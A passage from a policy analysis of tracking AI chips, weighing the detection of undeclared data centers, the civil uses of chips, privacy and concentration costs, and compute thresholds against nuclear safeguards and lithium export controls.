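Controls would fail at finding undeclared sites. A very large data center has distinctive cooling equipment and a heavy, constant demand for electricity. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of those to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that undeclared sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but much harder to detect below that size.

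That figure rests largely on one test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies or better methods may be able to find smaller sites, so the result shows only what public research can do now.

Nuclear inspectors also find it easier to check declared material than to rule out undeclared material. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 countries. For another 92, it could conclude this only about declared material. A chip registry would have the same limitation, because accurate records of known chips do not rule out unrecorded ones.

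This is a reason to start tracking new chips early. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before tracking began, and the number of those could not grow. Those older chips would also make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that H100s had dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 accounted for most of it. However, better training methods would let people do more with older chips, so an untracked H100 could become more dangerous even as its commercial value fell.

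### Who needs the controlled product

Lithium is also a general-purpose material. Manufacturers use it in batteries, glass, ceramics and lubricants, and doctors prescribe lithium compounds for bipolar disorder. Export controls on enriched lithium do not affect any of this trade because their threshold is just above the natural level of lithium-6. Batteries depend on lithium's chemistry, which is almost the same for both isotopes, so battery makers have no reason to pay for enrichment.

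The much smaller group of buyers above that threshold includes fusion researchers, users of certain radiation detectors, some medical users and governments that make nuclear weapons. The threshold separates people who want lithium for its chemistry from those who want it for nuclear reactions, but it doesn't separate civil buyers from military ones.

Most computer chips are likewise outside the controls on AI chips. The processors in cars, phones and washing machines are far too slow to reach the thresholds. The objection about general-purpose use therefore applies only to chips above the threshold, which still have many civil uses. Epoch AI describes three main uses among the largest owners: renting chips to customers, running their own AI laboratories, and supporting products such as search and advertising. It cannot say which of the three takes the most computing power.

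Meta and Google use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Many of these recommender systems now use large transformer models, the same broad type of neural network as chatbots. A company selling advertisements and a laboratory training a frontier model may therefore want the same chips, in which case regulators could not use a chip-speed threshold to distinguish between the two buyers.

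US export rules treat gaming chips more lightly and exempt recommender systems. The government had to add these judgments about purpose because the performance figure did not separate the users it wanted to control from those it did not. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, has a higher TPP than its A100 data-center chip. The lithium entry has only one exemption, although this advantage may shrink if fusion companies become large civil buyers of lithium enriched above the threshold.

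Few households or ordinary businesses buy thousands of data-center chips, so a quantity threshold can distinguish major computing operators from almost everyone else. Exceeding the threshold is enough reason to ask operators what chips they own, but not to assume they are doing anything dangerous.

General-purpose use is a stronger objection to bans and strict licensing than to registration. Many countries require owners to register their cars, even though nearly all cars have ordinary uses and cars far outnumber AI chips. Registration takes most owners little time and lets officials find a car's owner when something goes wrong.

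The owner of an AI chip is frequently not its main user. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the computing power they use. In early 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A registry of chip owners would list those cloud companies but might not include the developers. The cloud companies' customer records would identify the developers, but those records are more sensitive than ownership records.

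### The costs of wide tracking

A registry of chip locations and owners would reveal how much computing power each company has, and where. Many companies treat these details as commercial secrets, so researchers have to estimate them. A stolen copy of the registry would be useful to competitors, spies and saboteurs.

Monitoring what chips do would be more intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check the declarations. Some proposed methods would verify training without revealing the model or its data, but until they are ready, inspectors might see confidential material. This would especially concern hospitals or news organizations that rent computing power and would normally have nothing to do with arms control.

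Tracking could also restrict trade. Koopmanschap and Barten would by default deny any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the monitored system. A university in a country that had not joined could then lose access to new AI chips even if its research was harmless. They assess only whether enforcement is technically feasible, and warn that legal, commercial and political obstacles could block it before technical ones do.

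Concentrating chips in monitored sites also gives leverage to whoever controls those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten see an advantage in letting an operator cut electricity to every chip in a facility from a single point. A government could use the same control to cut off a political opponent or a foreign company. Tracking could also strengthen the five companies that already own most of the computing power, because smaller owners might prefer to rent from them rather than handle registration and inspections themselves. The size of that effect is unknown because no country has yet tried such a system.

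Barnett also expects that some governments would refuse to include chips in military data centers. Private companies would then bear the costs of tracking while some of the most sensitive computing went untracked. Countries with recognized nuclear arsenals have a similar exemption under nuclear safeguards.

Supporters of tracking can reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone. If it applied only to sites with at least 10,000 H100s, it might cover hundreds or low thousands of sites, many belonging to the same few companies. A small business with a rack of AI chips would have no new duties. This would ease much of the concern about privacy and paperwork, but not the concern about power, because a government would most want to control the largest sites.

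Nuclear safeguards already impose lighter rules on countries with little or no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, 99 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements had "small quantities protocols" at the end of 2024, which suspend many of the usual procedures. Fifteen countries still used the original version, and the IAEA could no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for any of them. The revised version restores a country's duty to report what it holds and the agency's right to inspect. A similar rule for chips would exempt small owners from inspections but still require a simple declaration, which would place a light duty on many more people.

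The case for a high threshold also weakens if the threshold has to fall. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If governments lowered a threshold of 10,000 H100s at the same rate, it would reach 100 H100s in about four years at the slow end and just over one year at the fast end. Tracking would then extend to many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies. Barnett thinks controls based on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.
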